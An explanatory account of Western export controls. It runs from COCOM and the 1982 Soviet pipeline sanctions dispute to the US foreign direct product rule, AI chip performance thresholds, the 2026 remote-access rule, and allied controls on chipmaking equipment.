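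A submarine's engines, pumps and hull make noise as well as its propeller. US Navy Secretary John Lehman put much of the blame for quieter Soviet submarines on John Walker, an American spy who had told the Soviet Union how the US Navy tracked them. One American specialist argued that the real advance was in propeller design. Soviet workers could finish quiet propellers by hand, though slowly, and American yards also did much of this work by hand.

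Norwegian officials made the more modest claim that the machines let the Soviet Union produce quiet propellers faster for a fleet of about 300 submarines. This claim fits this evidence better, and faster production would have been a military benefit even if Soviet engineers already knew how to make such propellers.

### A common enemy, and the end of COCOM

COCOM lasted despite these breaches because its members shared an enemy. They belonged to military alliances formed largely to deter the Soviet Union, and crises such as those over Berlin and Cuba reminded them of the danger of war. NATO also chose to offset the larger Soviet-bloc armies with better weapons, so its members had a direct interest in keeping their technological lead, as the National Academies explained in 1991.

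The embargo also cost COCOM members fairly little. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 per cent of members' overall trade, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Some companies, however, depended on Soviet orders.

These conditions disappeared after the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989. In 1990 COCOM cut its list of civilian technologies by a third and allowed licences for computers rated at up to 1,000 million bits per second. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which had agreed to prevent re-exports, could expect favourable treatment for machines twice as fast (Tech Monitor). In 1991 members cut the list by half and lifted restrictions on most sales of personal computers, workstations and minicomputers to the Soviet Union (Tech Monitor).

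The Soviet Union broke up that December. Western governments now wanted to trade with Russia and get its help keeping weapons technology from countries such as Iran and North Korea. Both aims were difficult while the embargo still targeted Russia. The members closed COCOM on 31 March 1994 and kept many of its controls under their national laws until the looser Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia, replaced it in 1996.

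## US re-export controls on COCOM allies and the 1982 pipeline dispute

The United States often wanted stricter controls than COCOM's other members would accept, so it also pressured individual governments and companies. It threatened to withhold aid and required its own licences for re-exports of American goods. In June 1982 it went further and forbade companies in Europe to deliver equipment they had made for a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments backed the deliveries, and the United States withdrew the ban five months later.

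### Aid, licences and the neutral states

The Battle Act of 1951 required the United States to stop aid to any country that knowingly let arms or nuclear materials go to the Soviet bloc. For other strategic goods, such as oil or machinery for making weapons, the president could continue the aid when stopping it would harm US security. In 1952, for example, Denmark kept its aid after a Danish shipyard delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union. The threat to cut off aid was hard to carry out because the aid was meant to strengthen these same countries against the Soviet Union.

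The United States continued to require re-export licences after the aid ended. *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink, 2022) traces these licences to the Export Control Act of 1949 and its regulations, which applied in part to "any person" inside or outside the United States. For example, a West German company that bought an American computer and later wanted to sell it to Hungary needed a licence from the United States as well as one from its own government under COCOM's rules. The United States also controlled some goods that COCOM did not.

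American officials could not police re-exports abroad, but they could cut off a company's access to American goods. In 1953 they did this to a Dutch trading company and its partners for diverting antibiotics and insecticides. But Voetelink cites a 1967 study that found no foreigner had been held criminally liable for a re-export that was legal where it took place.

Austria, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of COCOM, but they wanted American machinery and components. In 1951 Sweden and Switzerland reached quiet understandings with the United States to limit their sales of embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. The bargaining became more open in the 1980s. In 1984 the Swedish company Datasaab paid more than $3 million in penalties for breaking US export rules by selling the Soviet Union an air-traffic control system with American parts. Austria and Sweden tightened their controls on re-exports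 in the mid-1980s, after American officials warned them that they might lose access to advanced technology. From 1985 US law also allowed the government to treat countries outside COCOM like members if they adopted comparable controls, so neutral states could gain from cooperating without joining an anti-Soviet body.

### The arguments over Siberian gas

The pipeline from Urengoi in Siberia was the largest East–West trade project up to that time, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*. It could deliver nearly 30 billion cubic metres of gas a year to Western Europe for 25 years. European companies would supply much of the equipment, and European banks would lend the Soviet Union the money to buy it.

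The Reagan administration feared that its allies would come to depend on Soviet gas, which the Soviet Union could threaten to cut off in a crisis. It also worried about how the Soviet Union would use the earnings. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold 1982), a brief for the US Congress, cites a Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that gas sales might bring in $11.1 billion a year by the mid-1980s, which the Soviet Union could spend on Western technology. Supporters of sanctions, including the Heritage Foundation in *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), argued that the Soviet economy was especially vulnerable to Western pressure. American officials also objected to the cheap loans. German banks charged a nominal 7.8 per cent. Including the inflated price of the compressors, the rate was about 9.6 per cent, still below the rate at which banks lent to one another.

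European governments wanted to rely less on OPEC oil and to win pipeline orders for their industries in recession. The European Community (1982) calculated that Soviet gas would provide less than 4 per cent of its total energy even at the peak in 1990. That figure understates the risk, because a household or factory that burns gas cannot quickly switch to another fuel. West Germany claimed to have almost complete backup supplies, but the other importers did not yet have them. The Soviet Union did not cut off gas to Western Europe during the rest of the Cold War, though Russia stopped much of its gas supply to Europe in 2022.

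The allies also accused the United States of sparing its own exporters, since it was still selling the Soviet Union large quantities of grain. Lord Cockfield, the British trade secretary, called this "quite inequitable", according to Hansard (1982). The administration replied that the Soviet Union had to spend hard currency on grain but would earn it by selling gas.

COCOM offered the United States little help. In December 1981 France approved the sale of electronic control systems for the pipeline and announced that it would not refer the sale to COCOM, because it did not consider the equipment strategic.

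### From the December embargo to the June extension

Poland's government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. President Ronald Reagan held the Soviet Union partly responsible, and on 29 December he announced a ban on American exports of equipment and technology for transporting and refining oil and gas.

Gas loses pressure as it travels, so a long pipeline needs compressor stations to keep it moving. The ban affected European manufacturers because they had chosen turbines designed by the American company General Electric to drive the compressors, and General Electric supplied the rotors, the parts that spin. In January 1982 the US government refused the company a licence to export $175 million worth of rotors and other components.

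The Community's foreign ministers had said that they did not intend to undermine the American measures. Nine days later the West German economics minister, Otto Lambsdorff, told the cabinet that this promise covered only new contracts in which an American company was the main contractor. On that reading, it did not apply to the turbines, because General Electric was a subcontractor. Japan plainly undercut the United States by letting Komatsu complete a sale of pipe-laying machines similar to those that the American company Caterpillar could no longer sell.

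The December ban also left two ways around it. John Brown in Scotland and Nuovo Pignone in Italy had already received some rotors. The French company Alsthom-Atlantique could make more under a General Electric licence, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) thought it was the only European company able to do so.

American officials disagreed about whether to close these gaps. The CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (February 1982) records that the State Department opposed including subsidiaries and licensees while it was still trying to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures. On 18 June Reagan extended the ban to equipment made by foreign subsidiaries of American companies, even if it contained no American parts or technology, and to equipment that foreign companies made under American licences. The extended ban also applied to contracts signed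 before the December ban. The US Commerce Department estimated that the extension affected about 13 licensees and 7 subsidiaries.

The table combines contract figures from Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, with the shipments that Hardt and Gold list.

| Company | Work at stake | First shipment after the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Dresser France, owned by an American company | 21 compressors | 3 compressors, 26 August |
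| Nuovo Pignone, Italy | Contract worth $700 million | 2 compressors, by 6 September |
| John Brown, Britain | 21 turbines, worth $104 million | 6 turbines, 9 September |
| AEG-Kanis, West Germany | 47 turbines, worth DM 650 million | 2 turbines, by 5 October |

### Orders to deliver and American penalties

Dresser France had the earliest delivery date. Its parent company in Dallas told it to stop work, but on 23 August the French government ordered it to fulfil the contract. The government used a 1959 law that allowed it to requisition a company's services to meet the country's needs. The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982) reported that French opposition politicians questioned whether the order was legal. Dresser asked an American court to block any penalties while the case continued, but the judge refused.

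French police watched as workers loaded the compressors at Le Havre. The same day, the US Commerce Department barred Dresser France from receiving any American goods, services or technology. It imposed the same ban on Creusot-Loire, a French contractor, for helping with the shipment. This second ban came as a surprise, according to a news report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

A total ban on John Brown might have ruined a company already in financial trouble and would have embarrassed Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies. In early September the administration limited the penalties to oil and gas equipment and technology. John Brown, Nuovo Pignone and AEG-Kanis received this narrower penalty after making their own shipments. The US commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, estimated that the orders would cost each of the first four penalised companies between $75 million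 and $600 million in lost sales over three years, and American companies about $600 million.

Reagan lifted the December and June measures on 13 November. He announced a "substantial agreement" with the allies to restrict credit to the Soviet Union and not to sign new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. Three hours later the French foreign ministry declared that France was "not a party" to it. Perlow explains that Reagan needed something in return for lifting the sanctions, while France considered them illegal and did not want to appear to have made concessions to get them removed. Thatcher welcomed the decision and the talks on trade with the East (Hansard 1982).

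The threat of US penalties deterred some companies until another government intervened. Dresser France stopped work when its parent company told it to, and resumed only when the French government ordered it to. European governments could protect the exports they knew about, but a count of companies that defied the US controls would have missed any subsidiary that quietly turned down a Soviet purchase order.

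### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

International law distinguishes between making a rule and enforcing it. A state generally needs another state's consent to enforce its laws there, so American officials could not seize compressors in Le Havre. But they could stop American goods from leaving the United States, and they used this power to punish companies for their conduct in Europe. The dispute was about whether the United States had the right to make rules for those companies.

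A state that regulates conduct abroad needs a genuine connection to the person, property or conduct. Lawyers recognise several kinds of connection but disagree about how far some of them extend.

| Basis | What a state may regulate | Difficulty in the pipeline case |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct on its territory, including acts that begin abroad and are completed there | The companies made and shipped the equipment in Europe |
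| Effects | Conduct abroad with direct, foreseeable and substantial effects at home | The exports had no clear effect of this kind in the United States |
| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies, wherever they are | The companies were incorporated in Europe |
| Protection | Conduct abroad that threatens its security or basic functions, such as counterfeiting its currency | The United States had used its foreign-policy powers, not its national-security powers |
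| Universality | Crimes such as piracy and genocide, wherever they occur | Selling turbines is not such a crime |

The United States had its best claim to jurisdiction over foreign subsidiaries. It treated foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled as subject to American law. The European Community replied that a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, and cited the International Court of Justice's judgment in the Barcelona Traction case. That judgment concerned a state's right to bring a claim on behalf of a company, so it did not settle the question. A draft by the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers and judges, accepted some US power over foreign subsidiaries, but only where its use was reasonable. Perlow thought the pipeline rules failed this test because the United States imposed them for foreign policy reasons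 and the host governments strongly objected.

The US government based its claim over licensees on technology and contracts. General Electric's licensees had agreed to follow US regulations when they sold the resulting products to third countries. In the Dresser case, the government also argued that an export of technology continues for as long as a foreign company has a licence to use it. Perlow objected that the government's own regulations defined an export as the transmission or release of information, which ends once the information has left. The Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that private contracts cannot give a state powers that international law denies it. The licence clauses made it harder for companies to claim they had never accepted American rules, but the June measures also covered companies that had made no such promise and merely paid royalties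 to an American licensor.

The Community also pointed out that Congress had restricted American companies from taking part in foreign boycotts, yet the administration now wanted European companies to join an American one. It noted that the United States had let companies fulfil existing contracts during its earlier embargoes on grain sales to the Soviet Union and on trade with Iran.

American lawyers disagreed about whether Congress had authorised the measures. A Michigan Law Review note, *Extraterritorial Application of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, concluded that Congress had clearly intended to reach foreign subsidiaries and American technology. Perlow found the law's history ambiguous. He thought an American court might uphold the measures but had little doubt that they broke international law. The November settlement ended the cases before an American court could decide.

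### The Sensor judgment

A Dutch court did rule on the June measures. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell a French company geophones bound for the Soviet Union. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help find oil. Sensor refused to deliver them because of the American ban, and the buyer sued in The Hague.

The court decided the case on 17 September 1982 (published in English as *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992)). It found that Dutch law governed the contract because the seller was in the Netherlands. A Dutch court could still take account of a foreign rule with a strong enough connection to the case, unless the rule exceeded what international law allowed. The judge therefore examined the possible bases for the American ban.

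The judge ordered Sensor to deliver after rejecting three grounds for applying the American ban. The nationality principle did not apply because Sensor was a Dutch company, and the United States had agreed in a 1956 treaty to recognise it as one. The protective principle did not apply because the ban served American foreign policy rather than the security of the state. The judge also rejected the effects doctrine because he could not see how a non-American company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would directly harm anything inside the United States.

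A single judge gave the ruling in urgent proceedings, so it carried less weight than a decision by a higher court. Because the goods were not American in origin, the case also did not settle whether the United States could control the re-export of American parts. But the ruling gave European companies a clear warning that obeying an American ban might not excuse them from a contract.

### Blocking laws and IBM's computers

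Britain already had a blocking law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which let the government forbid companies to obey foreign measures. Parliament had passed it largely in response to American antitrust cases. On 30 June 1982 Lord Cockfield issued an order under the Act naming the American export rules as damaging to British trade. On 2 August he used a second power to forbid John Brown and three British subsidiaries of American companies to comply with the ban. He limited the directions to companies that had signed contracts before the American measures, to avoid escalating the dispute. In September the government gave similar directions to two more subsidiaries.

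A blocking law gives a company a legal reason to disobey foreign controls, but it does not remove the foreign penalty for doing so. John Brown still lost access to American oil and gas technology. The European Union adopted its own blocking law in 1996, at first to protect companies from US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya (Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021)).

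Britain and the United States soon quarrelled again, this time over computers. Around the start of 1984, IBM's British company told customers that they would need an American licence to resell certain advanced machines or even to move them within Britain. Paddy Ashdown, a Liberal member of parliament, took up the complaint, and the British attorney general later rejected the American claim as contrary to international law. The pipeline dispute had involved a few large exporters, but this rule affected ordinary users with no plans to trade with the Soviet Union. They had a practical reason to obey, since they might later need American parts or a newer model.

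### What the measures achieved

The administration expected the June extension to delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told the Senate in July 1982 that a significant delay was unlikely because the Soviet Union could combine the European turbines already available with its own smaller ones and a new Soviet model. Gas deliveries to France under the new contracts began in January 1984, close to schedule.

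The embargo may still have had an effect. The Soviet Union had spare capacity in its older pipelines, so it could begin deliveries before all the new compressors were working. It may also have diverted equipment from domestic pipelines, causing losses at home that would not show up in exports to Europe. But the embargo gave Soviet factories a strong reason to build turbines themselves. George Ball, a senior American diplomat in the 1960s, recalled that an earlier American attempt to stop sales of large steel pipe had a similar result. He said the Soviet ambassador later thanked him, saying that the embargo had forced the Soviet Union to build its own pipe mills.

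The measures did little for their stated purpose, reconciliation in Poland, and Reagan lifted them while martial law was still in force. He got more from the allies on economic policy, although they were moving towards stricter terms for Soviet loans before the penalties began. In May 1983 the members of the International Energy Agency agreed to avoid undue dependence on any one source of gas, but they set no firm limit on Soviet supplies.

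COCOM's members also agreed on tighter lists in July 1984, extending controls on software and telecommunications equipment while lifting them on some simpler computers. The pipeline dispute may have helped by making an agreed policy look better than another round of American penalties. But the members were already reviewing the lists, and the Farewell documents, which France had shared with the United States in 1981, gave them a separate reason to act. Allied governments were willing to enforce the controls they had agreed on, whereas they had ordered or encouraged their companies to break the pipeline ban.

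The damage to trust is harder to measure. According to the sanctions researcher Shagina, the French foreign minister said that the United States had declared "what amounts to economic warfare on her allies". The European Community warned that European companies would hesitate to license American technology if the US government could cancel their contracts at any time. American exporters shared this concern, and the US Chamber of Commerce had opposed the sanctions because they would damage the country's reputation as a reliable supplier. In 1985 Congress limited the president's power to use foreign-policy controls to break existing contracts, with an exception for serious threats to the United States, but it left the US claim to control re-exports in place.

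## How the foreign direct product rule reaches chips made abroad

In the pipeline dispute, the United States claimed authority over European companies because of their American owners, parts or licence agreements. Its AI chip rules can apply without any of these links. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), US law can cover a chip that a British company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes, because the factory uses machines based on American technology.

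### Three routes into US law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, goods outside the United States come under these regulations by three main routes.

US export regulations can reach products abroad by three routes. The simplest is based on origin, since American goods stay under US law wherever they go, as they did during the Cold War. Under the de minimis rule, the regulations also cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of its value. The third route, the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), can cover products that contain nothing American.

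Whether a product covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. Most American consumer goods go to most countries without one.

### Counting American parts

To apply the de minimis rule, a company divides the value of the controlled American content by the price of the finished product. It counts only content that would need a US licence if shipped to the same destination on its own, so the percentage can vary by destination. The limit is 25 per cent for most countries and 10 per cent for a few under embargo, such as Iran. For some products, including certain advanced chipmaking machines bound for China, the limit is zero.

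Suppose a company in Singapore sells an inspection machine for $1 million. The machine contains $200,000 worth of American parts that need a licence for export to either China or Iran, and $60,000 worth of simpler American parts that need one only for Iran.

| Sale | American content that counts | Share of price | Limit | Under US law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine to China | $200,000 | 20% | 25% | No |
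| Ordinary machine to Iran | $260,000 | 26% | 10% | Yes |
| Advanced chipmaking machine to China, with a listed American chip inside | Any amount | Any | 0% | Yes |

In the last case a single $20 chip would be enough, although the United States exempts machines from some allied countries.

The thresholds give manufacturers a reason to replace American parts. If the machine contained $260,000 worth of parts controlled for China, the company could avoid the rule by replacing $10,000 worth of them. It could not avoid the rule by inflating the machine's price, because the calculation must use fair market values.

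The calculation also leaves out any technology or source code that engineers used to design or make the product, a gap that the FDPR fills. Under the calculation, a chip from Taiwan may count as having no American content, even if engineers laid out its circuits with American software and etched them into the silicon with American machines.

### The FDPR's two-part test

Under the FDPR, a product comes under US law only if it meets two tests, one for how a company made it and one for where or to whom it is going.

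A product can meet the first part in two ways. It may be the "direct product" of listed American technology or software, such as a chip designed with a controlled American program. Or it may come from a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself the direct product of such technology. The equipment must be essential to production, though testing equipment counts. The equipment may be foreign, so a Japanese machine built with listed American technology can bring a factory's output under the rule.

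The regulations contain about a dozen versions of the rule, which BIS's *Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out side by side. Each version combines a list of American technologies with particular products, destinations or buyers. Four of them show how the versions differ.

| Version | Products covered | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Items under national-security controls | China, Russia and certain other countries |
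| Huawei | Anything made with listed electronics, computing or telecommunications technology | Any deal involving designated Huawei companies |
| Advanced computing | AI chips above set performance limits, and computers containing them | Anywhere in the world |
| Chipmaking equipment | Listed advanced machines | China, other states under a US arms embargo, and Macau |

The version for chipmaking equipment goes a step further back in the supply chain, covering a foreign machine that merely contains a chip from a plant with American-derived equipment. CSIS, a Washington research group, concluded in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that such plants make effectively every chip in the world. Almost any modern machine contains chips, so how a machine was made hardly limits this version of the rule. Its limits come from the list of machines, the destinations and the exemptions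 for allies.

### One chip and several buyers

Suppose a British company designs an AI chip, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and the British company sells it to a buyer in Germany. The chip has no American parts, but TSMC relies on American machines to make it, and the chip's performance puts it on the controlled list. The advanced computing version of the rule applies to any destination, so US law covers the chip even though it never enters the United States.

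The sale may still not need a licence.

| Buyer | US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A German company, for its own use | No |
| The German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| A German data centre that will rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company | Yes, since November 2026 |
| A Malaysian company, after resale from Germany | Yes, since November 2026, under a licence rule for five countries |

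The second row follows from a November 2023 requirement. Doubts arose about it after the US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

TSMC often cannot test what a customer's design will do before deciding how to treat the chip. Since January 2025, chip factories and packaging companies have therefore had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, unless its designer is on an approved or authorised list. They can overcome the presumption by, for example, confirming that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers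 that are based, or whose parent companies are based, in countries to which AI chip exports require a licence.

### Total processing performance

The controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which combines speed with the size of the numbers the chip handles. The formula is

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

where *M* is the greatest number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and *b* is the length of the numbers in bits. Manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations in their advertised speeds, so the advertised figure already includes the factor of 2. The calculation ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for data in which many of the numbers are zero.

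Nvidia's H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations a second, but 1,979 × 8 gives the same result. Multiplying by the bit length, *b*, keeps a company from changing a chip's rating by quoting its speed for longer or shorter numbers.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP |
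|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 |

The main limit is 4,800, with lower limits for chips that have high performance for their area. In October 2022 the United States controlled chips at this level only if they could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its leading chip but had slower connections to other chips. BIS found that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped the connection test in October 2023. By then Nvidia had sold many H800s in China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, as CSIS notes.

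Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just below another limit of 2,400. The chip had fast memory, which helps run AI models but does not count towards TPP. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications to sell some faster chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed a refusal. According to BIS (2026), a chip qualifies if its TPP is less than 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data to and from memory, is less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The agency named the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X is only 82 points below the TPP limit, which suggests that officials chose the figure with existing products in mind. According to the Compute Law Blog, the policy covers only direct exports from the United States.

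### From the 1959 rule to Huawei

Accounts of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) usually trace it to 1959. The national security version keeps the rule's traditional form. It covers controlled goods that foreign companies make with sensitive American technology and send to certain countries. Whether it applies depends on the product and the destination, regardless of the buyer.

In 2020 the United States aimed the rule at a single company, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer Huawei. In May 2019 it had put Huawei on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. American suppliers then needed permission to sell to Huawei, but TSMC could keep making chips that Huawei had designed. A new version of the FDPR covered those chips in May 2020. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so in August BIS extended the rule to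 any deal in which Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the end-user. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* dates the present licence requirement to that August rule.

The Huawei version became a model for others. On 3 February 2022, BIS put the traditional and Huawei rules, previously in different parts of the regulations, in one section without changing what they covered (Global Compliance News, *BIS Issues Final Rule to Clarify, Reorganize, and Correct*, 2022). Three weeks later, less than 24 hours after Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS announced two more versions, aimed at Russia and Belarus, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

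### Chips, machinery and memory

In October 2022 the United States applied the FDPR to advanced chips and supercomputers for China. It also widened the rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). With the Huawei rule, the United States had shown that it could stop a foreign factory from serving one customer. The new rules restricted a technology in the same way, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by setting up a subsidiary with a different name.

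Chinese companies were also getting controlled chipmaking machines and spare parts from American suppliers through foreign partners. The United States gradually extended the FDPR in response, with the largest change in December 2024. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* created new versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply an AI processor with data. BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List at the same time.

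South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory. Because the regulations list this memory in the same entry as AI processors, the advanced computing version of the FDPR covers it when its makers use American-derived equipment. The United States gained control over a key component without needing South Korea to change its export law.

The advanced computing version of the rule applied mainly to certain destinations and to companies headquartered there until January 2025, when the United States extended it to the whole world. In August 2026, the model certificate that BIS offers suppliers to help customers work out whether a product is covered still listed the older, narrower set of destinations.

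### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H200s could rent them abroad, sending in its data and receiving the results while the chips stayed where they were. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

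The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, according to BIS (2026). It controls the supply of chips to data centres that provide a "significant" amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies headquartered in China, another state under a US arms embargo, or Macau. It does not declare that renting out computing power is an export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that applications will be judged case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

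"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H200s at 15,832 TPP each. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which R1 is based, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so that cluster totals about 32 million TPP, and the limit is a little over a third of that. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power for many ordinary purposes, but it would need much more time to train a model the size of V3.

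The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones. If an operator gave a Chinese customer 500 H200s at each of two separate sites, each site would provide 7.9 million TPP, which is within the limit. If the sites shared work as a single system, their combined 15.8 million TPP would exceed it.

The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. An operator that bought its chips for German customers needs a licence before it switches enough of them to a Chinese customer, even if it did not buy them from the original exporter. The 90-day grace period for operators that were already serving Chinese companies ends on 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable". Operators cannot rely on the de minimis rule either. If a foreign company builds covered American chips into a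 far more valuable server, the licence requirement still applies to the chips.

The November rule also kept the worldwide scope that the FDPR for AI chips had gained in January 2025. A chip that goes from Taiwan to Germany without a licence therefore remains under US law, and its owner may need permission to resell it. This scope also lets the United States add licence requirements quickly. When it decided to require licences for five more countries, it did not first have to extend the FDPR to them.

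### Why foreign companies obey

A foreign company could object, as the European Community did in 1982, that the United States has no right to regulate its sales. Large chip companies have generally complied because they need American supplies.

Huawei provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the year before the Huawei rule. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May 2020 and ended shipments that September. If TSMC had kept supplying Huawei, the United States could have cut off the machines, spare parts and software that TSMC needed to serve its other customers. As in the earlier numerical example, that penalty would have cost TSMC more than losing Huawei's business.

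Being on the Entity List can also disrupt a company's use of equipment it already has. Under the regulations, a key that renews a software licence needs the same export permission as the software, so a listed chip designer may be unable to renew the programs it uses every day. In September 2025 the United States extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but that November it suspended the change for a year as part of a deal with Beijing.

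Companies that break the rule can also face civil penalties of up to $374,474 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. In April 2023 Seagate, a hard drive maker, agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives made outside the United States. The US government found that Seagate had considered only the last stage of manufacture when it decided that the FDPR did not apply. Seagate's two main rivals had obeyed the rule and stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and Seagate took over their business. The fine was meant to make this undercutting unprofitable.

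The United States also pressures governments. In the November 2026 rule, it threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on their chip supplies.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

TSMC's compliance did not keep all its chips from Huawei. In October 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after noticing that one of Sophgo's chips matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Estimates of how many such chips reached Huawei range from about two to three million.

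In November 2024, the US government told TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, it put Sophgo on the Entity List and introduced the presumption about advanced chips. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

TSMC gave up Huawei, a major customer, when the United States named it, which shows how strong the pressure was. But Huawei apparently still got the chips through a company that was not then on the Entity List. The presumption addresses this by making the factory responsible for establishing what a chip is, so it can no longer simply accept the customer's description.

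### Knowledge and enforcement

Many of these rules depend on what a company knows. US law counts awareness of a "high probability" that a fact is true as knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by refusing to ask questions. But prosecutors still have to show what the company knew or deliberately ignored, and a buyer can conceal its identity by using several intermediaries. The remote-access rule therefore requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to check who owns and controls their customers.

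Four unconnected data centres could also each provide 700 H200s to a Chinese company without exceeding the threshold, although the total of 2,800 would be greater than DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. The provision on linked centres should cover a company that combines them to train one model, but it appears to allow a company to run separate copies of a finished model at each site.

BIS has few people to check such arrangements. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The United States also cannot search a foreign data centre without the host government's consent. In November 2026 House Democrats asked for records on an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled the investigation.

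### Companies with little left to lose

The threat of losing American supplies has less effect on a company that has already lost them. The controls hurt Huawei badly at first, but in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. Lind and Mastanduno write that Huawei recovered by developing its own technology and expanding into new products, including an operating system that competes with those of Google and Apple. SMIC still relied on foreign machines, so Huawei still needed some foreign technology.

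On paper, the FDPR can cover chips that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese customer, if the factory uses machines derived from American technology. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI processors anywhere in the world risked breaking US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A Chinese company that bought only Chinese processors had little reason to heed the warning, but a data centre in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that also wanted Nvidia chips had much more to lose by ignoring it.

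## How the Netherlands, Japan and other allies were brought into chip controls

SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers need foreign machines, and many of the best come from the Netherlands and Japan. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it had no agreement with either country. American companies had to stop supplying China's most advanced factories, while Dutch and Japanese competitors could continue. According to CSIS, a US official admitted at the time that the controls would become less effective unless other countries joined. The United States could threaten foreign companies with the FDPR, but it first asked their governments to adopt their own rules.

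### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement could not act

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in 1996, was the obvious forum for chip controls. Most US allies base their national lists on its common list of dual-use items. But all 42 members, including Russia, must agree to each new entry. CSIS notes that additions usually come once a year, and that a new item can take up to three years to add even in favourable circumstances.

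China is not a member of Wassenaar, so it cannot block the group's decisions. But the group cannot single China out, because its founding document says the arrangement will not be directed against "any state or group of states". Wassenaar members also lack the veto over individual sales that COCOM members had. So even if they had agreed to put a machine on the control list, the Dutch government could still have licensed its sale to China.

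### Matching lists without Russia

Some governments have worked around Russia's veto through an approach known informally as "Wassenaar minus one". They agree on the technical wording of an entry among themselves, and each then adds it to its own national control list. Spain, France, Britain and Canada did this in 2023 and 2024 for items such as quantum computers and certain chipmaking equipment. The United States followed in September 2024.

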